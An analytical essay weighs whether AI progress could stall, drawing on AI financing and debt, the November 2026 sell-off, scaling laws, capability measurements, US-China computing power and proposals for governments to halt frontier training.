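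Real companies have similar ties. Nvidia holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), the bank's vice-president writes that circular financing is making "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

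Microsoft's AI revenue may depend heavily on OpenAI, in which Microsoft is also an investor. In *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)*, Ed Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the boom, estimates from Microsoft's disclosures that OpenAI supplied around 70 per cent of its AI revenue in the 2026 fiscal year, and more than 7 per cent of its total revenue. He uses this to argue that hyperscalers are not making much cash from AI. If his estimates are right, AI brought in about a tenth of Microsoft's revenue, and customers other than OpenAI only about 3 per cent.

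The $100 billion is better evidence of demand, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell to people and businesses that want to use AI. Revenue on that scale is hard to explain by curiosity alone, though some customers may still be experimenting. Senator cites one survey in which 78 per cent of organisations used AI for at least one purpose, and an MIT project's finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Both figures predate most of the growth in revenue, so a repeat of the MIT study would probably find a lower failure rate.

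Companies charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text. The price of tokens from leading models has fallen by more than half since June, according to 许's *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*, a Chinese-language account of Bank of America research. Cheap open models are part of the reason. Customers will probably use more AI as prices fall, but a company that halves its price has to double its sales volume to keep its revenue level.

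### From spare cash to borrowed money

A company can report revenue and profit while its free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, is negative. Croucher reports that the ECB found free cash flow turned negative this year at most US hyperscalers.

A company can report a large profit while its free cash flow is negative. Suppose its operations bring in $100 billion a year and it spends $120 billion on equipment that lasts six years. Its free cash flow is −$20 billion. But accountants spread the cost of the equipment over six years, so only $20 billion counts against the first year's profit, which is about $80 billion. If the company spends the same amount every year, the annual charge reaches $120 billion by the sixth year, and the company makes a loss unless its revenue has grown. Healthy profits early in a building boom are therefore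 weak evidence that the investment will pay off.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for nearly all their investment out of operating cash, most of it from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, but that cash is no longer enough. Morgan Stanley expects them to invest more than $1.2 trillion in 2027 and bring in about $1 trillion, according to 董's *AI“资本局*, another Chinese account of bank research.

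Shareholders have filled part of the gap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used to spend more than $60 billion a year buying back its own shares. It has stopped, and in the second quarter of 2026 it sold $50 billion of new shares. Together these steps made more than $110 billion available for data centres.

Companies took on over $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to US Federal Reserve figures reported in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Bank of America says debt appeals to hyperscalers because it costs them about 5 per cent after tax, while shareholders expect a return of more than 11 per cent. Of the $568 billion of AI debt that the bank had counted by September, 46 per cent was bonds from companies with good credit ratings and 45 per cent was private loans, which are harder for outsiders to track.

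Hyperscalers also have large commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. A hyperscaler signs a long lease on a data centre that nobody has built yet.
2. A separate company, known as a special-purpose vehicle, takes ownership of the project and borrows the money. Lenders agree because they trust the hyperscaler to pay the rent.
3. The vehicle builds and equips the data centre.
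4. The hyperscaler starts to use it. Under US accounting rules, the lease only now appears on the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

Meta used a joint venture of this kind for Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 per cent of the venture, which kept the full debt off Meta's books. The bonds paid 6.58 per cent interest.

The ECB estimates such commitments at more than $4 trillion for eight companies, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion for seven. These totals include more than borrowed money. In Morgan Stanley's similar count, $1.7 trillion was promises to buy things such as chips, and $1.1 trillion was rent on leases that had not yet started. A company that keeps growing will want most of what it has promised to buy. If demand falls short, it will have to pay for capacity it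 does not need or try to renegotiate.

Chipmakers have begun to guarantee their customers' debts as well. In one $35 billion deal, Broadcom guaranteed most of the bonds that paid for its own chips. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent on the guaranteed bonds but demanded 8.5 per cent on the rest, which suggests that they trust Broadcom much more than the AI laboratories that will use the chips. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that such complicated financing makes it harder to tell who would bear the losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

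Forecasts of total spending differ. The ECB cites an estimate of about $5.5 trillion by 2030 for the biggest US technology companies, while the ratings agency S&P expects six companies to spend more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030, as EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports.

### The falls of November 2026

Kitson (2026) reports in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that in late October Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled that they would keep spending heavily on data centres and chips. Investors might have welcomed this a year or two earlier, but this time they sold, and fears about the spending helped to cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies.

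The losses worsened on 5 November, when the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent to end the day 11.9 per cent below its October record. Nvidia lost 9.3 per cent and its rival AMD 17.3 per cent, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering ever. They rose 17 per cent on their first day. AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports that they lost more than 8 per cent on the second day and closed near the offer price, while the Nasdaq fell 5.28 per cent and erased its gains for the year. The index lost 10 per cent over the week, its worst since March 2020.

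NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) gives three main reasons for the bad week. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time in over three years, making borrowing more expensive. The Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and promised to slow data-centre construction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his personal conduct, although the board reinstated him on 23 November. Investors were also asking whether the boom could last.

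None of the three reasons concerns what AI can do. In November 2026 investors worried about the cost of capital and the amount being spent, whereas the sponsors of the 1960s and 1970s withdrew because translations read badly or Harpy could not follow ordinary speech.

Forecasts of spending have come down since, though demand for computing seems to have held up. Thoelcke's *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (2026) reports that on 12 November analysts were trimming their estimates while companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years. The largest cuts, in December, were for CoreWeave and similar smaller companies, known as "neoclouds". Bloomberg Intelligence now expects them to invest $755 billion between 2027 and 2030, about 40 per cent less than it previously forecast. It cut its figures by 11 per cent for Microsoft and only 2 per cent for Amazon,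 according to *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

Bloomberg Intelligence blamed expensive capital, slow permits and construction delays. Neocloud shares fell on 7 December, but the trading firm Jane Street agreed the same day to invest another $3 billion in CoreWeave, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). A week earlier, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo had said that growth in the hyperscalers' AI investment may have peaked. Spending can keep rising after its growth peaks, and these are analysts' forecasts, not company decisions. Nvidia, however, has changed its position and now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about financing its customers.

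### Why a crash need not bring a winter

In a financial crash, share and bond prices collapse and investors lose money. A crash can cause a research winter, in which people who want to develop AI cannot get funds or staff, but often a technology spreads even while its investors are ruined.

British railway shares fell by about 60 per cent between 1845 and 1850, but the country kept its railways. In the late 1990s American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and many of them went bankrupt. Croucher points out that demand eventually caught up and the networks did not go to waste. The Federal Reserve says today's investment may soon outpace the telecoms boom. The ECB warns that a boom financed by debt can end in overbuilding and losses even if AI transforms the economy.

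Corporate investment in AI fell by about 49 per cent from 2014 to 2015, early in the deep-learning boom. Research continued, and the fall is not usually called an AI winter.

The hyperscalers also depend less on lenders than the size of their debts suggests. Bank of America expects eight companies, mostly hyperscalers, to bring in $3.3 trillion from their operations between 2026 and 2028 and to invest $3.7 trillion. Without borrowing, they could still fund almost 90 per cent of that investment if they stopped paying dividends and buying back shares. No sponsor in the 1980s had comparable protection against a loss of credit. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the forecast depends on AI customers continuing to pay and because the total obscures the position of neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which have to borrow to buy chips. A severe crash would probably also cause a recession,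 reducing the advertising and shopping that supply much of the cash. Large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centres and related borrowers, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

In the spring of 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, a researcher on AI governance put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5 per cent, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment. The researcher argued mainly that AI products would soon be profitable, and that money would leave only if AI stopped becoming more useful. The forecast was right about demand. But in 2023 the hyperscalers still paid for their data centres largely out of their own cash, so a winter that began in the bond market seemed remote, whereas it now looks more likely.

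The 2023 definition of a winter is also out of date. If the five companies halved their spending from its 2026 level, they would still invest over $400 billion a year, far more than all corporate investment in AI in 2024. The cut would count as a winter under that definition and would hurt anyone who had lent to a neocloud, but researchers would have more computing power than they had two years earlier.

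### What a crash could still stop

The comparison with railways is imperfect because a passenger in 1850 needed only the lines that already existed, whereas developing AGI requires continued funding. If a crash left AI assistants in every office but ended the attempt to build better ones, existing AI would keep spreading but AGI would get no closer. The dot-com crash had a similar effect on a small scale, ending Webmind while the internet kept growing.

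Frontier training, the training of models more capable than any before, is especially exposed because it constantly needs large new outlays. Neural networks survived the 2000s partly on a Canadian grant of about $1 million a year, which would be too little to train a leading model today. The equipment also ages much faster than railway track or optical fibre, which can sit idle for years and still be useful. According to Lichtenberg, one of the ECB's worries is that some loans will outlast the assets they paid for. After a long slump, companies would have to replace many obsolete chips before they could resume training.

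Competition gives each laboratory a strong reason to keep training frontier models, because one that stopped while its rivals continued would soon have an inferior product. But if money became scarce for all of them at once, they could all slow down without losing customers to one another, and live on sales of their existing models.

Some things would limit the damage from a crash. Trained models do not wear out, and researchers can keep studying and improving them. Creditors who seized a bankrupt company's chips would want to rent them out, probably at a low price, which would help universities and small firms. Google could keep funding its AI research from advertising. A crash would therefore be most dangerous for independent laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic raised its money before the worst of the fall.

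Another advantage of the present boom over the 1980s is that companies sell much the same general-purpose models that their researchers are trying to turn into AGI. An improvement that customers will pay for is therefore often progress towards AGI as well, whereas the profitable parts of expert systems led away from general intelligence.

Revenue therefore makes it very unlikely that a few disappointed officials could again end most of the field's funding, as they could in the earlier winters. A two- or three-year interruption in the largest training runs is easier to imagine, because those runs depend on investors' confidence as well as on customers. Such an interruption would barely weaken a forecast that AGI will probably arrive by 2040, but anyone who calls AGI certain by 2030 has to rule it out, which is hard to do after November 2026.

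## Scaling laws and whether progress will continue

Investors are more likely to keep paying for AI if they know roughly what the next model will be able to do, which earlier sponsors mostly did not. DARPA funded five years of speech research before concluding that the Harpy speech system was too rigid for a cockpit. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that twentieth-century AI kept impressing people on toy problems and then failing on problems of practical size, whereas in the 2010s neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another. Defenders of the present boom add that companies can predict how much deep learning will improve with more computation, so their sponsors are unlikely to be surprised in the same way.

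The argument explains most of the old collapses, but not all. For example, Congress cut Strategic Computing in 1986 to reduce the deficit, before anyone could judge the results.

### What the curve measures

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, or "loss", to the model's size, training data and computation. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a 10 per cent chance would have a loss of 2.3. At 50 per cent the loss would be 0.69, and at 100 per cent it would be zero.

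Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the connection strengths that a network learns) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth 40-fold and shift the loss by only a few per cent. Scale mattered a great deal. With enough data and a model of the best size, loss $L$ depended on computation $C$ as

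$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which lowers it by about 11 per cent. Starting from a loss of 3, the formula gives:

| Computation | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Halving the loss would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times the computation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

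### The correction of 2022

Two years later DeepMind researchers revised the law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess the next word. They estimated it at 1.69.
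- $A/N^{a}$ is the penalty for a model of limited size, with $A = 406.4$ and $a = 0.34$.
- $B/D^{b}$ is the penalty for limited training, with $B = 410.7$ and $b = 0.28$.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised a laboratory with ten times the computation to make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, which is about 3.2. By that standard DeepMind's own Gopher was four times too large, so they used about the same computation to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text. Putting both models into the formula gives:

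| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. This result supports the claim that researchers can predict a model's loss before they train it. It also means laboratories had used their computation inefficiently for two years by following the first scaling law. A scaling law describes one way of training, and researchers may find a better one.

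The newer formula makes the returns look smaller. Ten times Chinchilla's computation, divided equally between size and data, would lower its loss from 1.937 to about 1.865. That is less than 4 per cent, compared with 11 per cent under the older formula, which has no $E$. The part of the loss above $E$ would fall by 29 per cent, so the same improvement can look tiny or large depending on whether $E$ is included.

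The fit is also less exact than its decimal places suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale and saw some curvature at the upper end of their data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, disputes the narrow margins of error they reported.

### What a lower loss is worth

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but customers pay for results such as a working program or a correct contract. The connection between the two can be loose. Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of a large set of multiple-choice questions correctly, over seven points more than Gopher, and it was better at high-school mathematics. But it scored 32 per cent on college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37, and was slightly worse at formal logic. Chance may explain some of this, since there are few questions in each subject. Still, a company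 that knew Chinchilla's loss to three decimal places would not have known which subjects would improve, let alone what anyone would pay for the model.

The cost of each step is much easier to predict. Haigh reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and that developers expected the next generation to cost more than $1 billion per model. Two more tenfold increases would bring the cost to $100 billion, and a third would bring it to $1 trillion, more than the five largest spenders will invest in all their infrastructure in 2026. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce these sums, but they have to improve about as fast as computation grows to keep the cost from rising.

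Text may also run short. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. The best amount of training text for a model with 10 trillion parameters is 292 trillion tokens by one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods and about 1,400 trillion by another, so the law is imprecise at that scale. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, give or take a factor of three. Laboratories can reuse text or have models write more, but neither is certain to work as well as new human writing.

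Chips and electricity are the nearer constraint on scaling. Waiting lists for rented chips and delays to new data centres are early signs of it. These shortages are more likely to slow progress than to end it.

### Practice and longer thinking

Both formulas describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, laboratories have also put large amounts of computation into reinforcement learning and into generating answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. When generating an answer, a "reasoning model" first writes out intermediate steps and may try several approaches. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily as the company multiplied the computation used for either training or answering.

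Both methods work best where a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of finding the solution at least once is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, in ten attempts and over 99 per cent in fifty. The extra attempts are worthwhile if a program can test each answer. But when the task is to choose a promising research topic, fifty attempts produce fifty suggestions, and the model has no reliable way to choose between them.

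Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures, and was best described as a jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, but it had only a year of earlier data for comparison.

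This weakens the argument from predictability a little, even though it is a good sign for progress. Several curves fitted the accelerating measures about equally well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Some of the acceleration may also be a one-off. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of a laboratory's training computation, the laboratory can increase it tenfold by adding 9 per cent to the total. Once it takes half, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Investors now depend on methods whose scaling is less well understood than that of pre-training.

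### The claims that progress had stalled

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller gains than they had hoped for from their newest models. Haigh, writing at about the same time, doubted that chatbots could reason at all. He gave ChatGPT six versions of the Monty Hall problem, altered so that switching doors no longer helps, and it wrongly advised switching every time. By August 2025 Morrison had declared that hopes for scaling, emergent properties and reasoning had all failed. He cited Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who said there was "absolutely no way" that language models of the usual kind would reach human intelligence, and François Chollet, who called them a dead end. Morrison wrote that gold-medal scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad did not alter his conclusion, because specialised systems had achieved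 them.

Many people who followed AI closely also thought it was slowing down. METR measures how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that its result was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best. One reader replied that GPT-5 would probably be the year's biggest release and that they did not expect a much better model by December.

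| Date | Model | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| By May 2026 | Longest measured | 12 hours |

The second figure comes from the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The third comes from foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, which adds that 12 hours was close to the most METR could then measure. The length had grown more than fivefold in nine months, doubling about every four months. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do.

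Progress in mathematics was even faster. In September 2026, AI solved a problem that researchers had expected to remain unsolved until about 2054, and OpenAI has published results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and computational complexity. A model that only repeated familiar puzzles could not have produced these results, so Haigh's test was a fair criticism of one chatbot but a poor guide to what the method could achieve. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's general index of ability as 166. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in mid-2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 about fourteen months later. Points on the index have no fixed meaning, but a rise of 16 in the little over a year since GPT-5 shows that progress has not stalled.

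Morrison therefore declared reasoning a failure shortly before it produced some of the best results in the history of AI. The narrower claim, that language models will never become AGI, is still open. In the first half of 2026, the AI news site The Decoder reported that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead end and wanted new designs. It also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist found progress surprisingly slow.

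### AI at work on AI

Results from ordinary work are a better guide to usefulness than either loss or olympiad medals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's researchers could hand a task to an AI agent and get it done without further help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

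| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half as long in March. By that measure the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the models. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

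OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents valuable. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October and, when asked a hypothetical survey question, said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the best agents. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, used the same data to criticise forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. A projection from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best model of 1 September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal work. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the gap to 33 times. Naam considers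 the objection that people give agents some impossible tasks, which count as failures. This could matter a lot when the standard is 80 per cent, but his main point is sound. Benchmarks use tidy tasks with clear answers, and a model's score on them overstates how reliably it does someone's job.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June, when it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not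 fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Judgement may improve too, and AI that does half the routine work can speed up research while people do the rest. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed suggests that something like this has happened there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

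### Moore's law and the Lisp machines

Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, was already a well-known and predictable trend in the 1980s. At that rate, transistor counts grew about 32-fold during the decade, and the trend continued through the collapse of the expert systems industry. It contributed to that collapse, because cheap general-purpose workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines. A correct forecast of the chips of 1990 would therefore not have protected investors in a Lisp machine maker such as Symbolics from losing their money.

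Scaling laws are a better basis for a business plan than Moore's law was, because they relate computation to how well an AI program performs, while Moore's law had no bearing on whether an expert system's rules would stay consistent. But Moore's law never depended on AI's sponsors, because other customers paid for faster chips. Only AI companies and their backers have much reason to pay for larger training runs, and if they stop paying, the runs will stop getting larger.

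Predictable improvement makes it less likely that researchers will suddenly discover that a method fails at practical size, which was one cause of past winters. But nobody can infer from it at what loss a model would count as AGI, or whether any loss would be low enough. Investors could also still withdraw. The sponsors of the 1970s did so because the results surprised them, but a company that can estimate the price and benefit of the next tenfold increase in scale may decide that it is not worth the money.

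## Rival states, many funders and the power to stop AI

If one company decides that the next training run is not worth the money, its rivals can still go ahead with theirs. Defenders of inevitability rely heavily on this point. In the 1970s a few officials could end most of a country's AI funding, but now the United States, China, smaller states and many companies all pay for AI, so no single funder can stop it by withdrawing.

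The strength of this argument depends on how independent the sponsors are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five sponsors has a 20 per cent chance of giving up within a decade. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give up is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. With ten sponsors it is about 1 in 10 million. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single event, such as a treaty or the loss of a shared chip supplier, stops them all. Then the chance of losing every sponsor is at least 5 per cent, however many there are.

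### South Korea's AI spring

American AI research kept growing after Britain's Science Research Council lost faith in the field in 1973, so even in the 1970s one sponsor's withdrawal did not stop AI research. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI publications and funding rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when American and British sponsors were cutting back.

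His source, Shin's *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (2018), supports the claim about publications better than the claim about funding. Shin counted Korean books and articles with the keywords "brain", "neuro" or "artificial intelligence", so the count probably includes some neuroscience. Shin also reports that government and industry both paid for AI research, but gives no amounts.

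South Korea funded AI research for local reasons. The military government that took power in 1980 promoted computers partly to gain legitimacy. But using a computer required some English, and there was no agreed way for a keyboard to handle Hangul, the Korean alphabet. A group of researchers, several of whom had returned from the United States in 1985, wanted computers that could read handwritten Korean. This was hard because Hangul combines 14 consonants and 10 vowels into characters that often look alike. Some of the researchers turned to neural networks, and in 1994 they hosted an international conference with 300 papers from twenty countries.

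The group's chairman, Kim Jin-Hyung, knew about the American disappointments and warned his colleagues against exaggerated claims. South Korea still had reasons to continue, as defenders of inevitability would predict. But it was paying for machines that could read Korean, not for AGI. Even if AI has many sponsors, very few of them may be funding general intelligence.

### Who pays now

In the United States, companies supply most of the money for AI, and the federal government has mostly encouraged them. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

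China's government also spends heavily on AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that China was developing everything from chips to applications, but that its policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and mainly wanted AI to be useful across the economy. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his goal. If Chan is right, Americans who say that China will build AGI if they don't are treating DeepSeek's ambition as government policy. The Chinese government could still decide to pursue AGI, especially if an American company came close to it.

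China also has far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects estimates by the research group, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
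| A leading data centre | Colossus 2, about 1.2 million H100 equivalents | Horinger, 81,000 H100 equivalents |
| Computing power of AI chips made in 2026 | Nvidia = 100 | Huawei = less than 4 |
| AI revenue of leading companies | OpenAI and Anthropic = 100 | Six Chinese companies = about 10 |

The figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre and the world's largest for AI, is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, which would be 12 per cent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

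A single data centre is a poor measure of a country's computing power, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total equivalent to around 2 million H100s, which is more than Colossus 2 has but is spread across many companies and sites.

A tenfold shortage of computing power need not mean a long delay. If the computing power available to a Chinese laboratory grew fourfold a year, the laboratory would make up the shortage in about twenty months. But getting enough chips would be difficult, because advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would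 reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

American decisions therefore affect how fast China can move. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. If the US government stopped its own AI companies, it would face a much slower rival by keeping its export controls than by allowing those chip sales.

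Other states are spending on AI too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s future hinges on national AI transition over next 5 years* (2025) reports that South Korea plans to invest 100 trillion won ($73 billion) and hopes to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. But most of these programmes have to buy American-designed chips, so the new funders are not very independent of the United States.

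Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers publish the trained connection strengths for anyone to download. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that their use is growing, and that Chinese chips now run popular models and are starting to train new ones. No government can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. After a ban on new training, people would therefore still have roughly the best open models of the day and could keep adapting them cheaply, but making a much more capable model would still take a great deal of computing power.

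### A few companies and fewer chip makers

Borretti and Lovely both think AI would be easier to halt than its long list of sponsors suggests. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti argues that there are in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, and that each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. The few people who can make these advances keep moving between companies, and everyone adopts the same methods at about the same time. Borretti asks how anything so centralised can be inevitable. Nuclear weapons once looked much harder to contain, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted them and even a country as poor as North Korea built them.

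Two frontier companies is a low count, because Google has a good claim to be a third, but the general point is sound. Control of AI computing power became more concentrated even as more countries announced AI programmes. By Epoch AI's estimate, five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. In The Guardian, Lovely suggests using this concentration to control AI. Governments could order cloud companies to halt any next-generation training run that broke the rules, with a threshold high enough to affect only developers that can spend more than $100 million on a single run. He is responding to an entrepreneur who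 said regulation was impossible "unless you control every line of written code".

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI worked out Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images and the size of its cooling equipment, so a government with spies and inspectors could presumably do better. But satellite images can't show what the chips are calculating, so a regulator would need access to the computers or their records to tell whether a company was training a new model or running an old one for customers.

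A company could get around Lovely's $100 million threshold by dividing its work into several runs that each cost less, and reinforcement learning makes this easier because a developer can keep improving a model it has already trained. The cost of reaching any given ability also falls as chips and methods improve. If it fell by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold and watching more people. A halt might slow the fall in costs, since much of the research behind it depends on large experiments, but costs would still fall.

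Both writers also answer the objection that China would carry on alone. Borretti argues that if Americans can see why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, the Chinese can too, and that neither country wants to destroy itself. Lovely thinks countries could use treaties to share the benefits of advanced AI, and cites the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers of those chemicals could sell substitutes, which made the ban much easier to accept. Lovely wants to keep specialised AI for medicine and science, and would presumably call it a partial substitute for AGI. Borretti's answer works only if both governments expect a catastrophe, because a government that thinks AGI would be merely risky might still prefer to get it first.

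### What governments could order in December 2026

No federal law in the United States yet lets a regulator halt the development of a frontier model on the ground that it is dangerous. The main measures stood as follows in early December:

| Measure | Status | What it would allow or require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Emergency orders to halt dangerous models; government tests; limits on how fast capabilities grow |
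| MONITOR Act | Bill in the Senate | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill in the House | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Illinois legislation | State law | Transparency and safety standards |
| EU AI Act | Law | Power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market |

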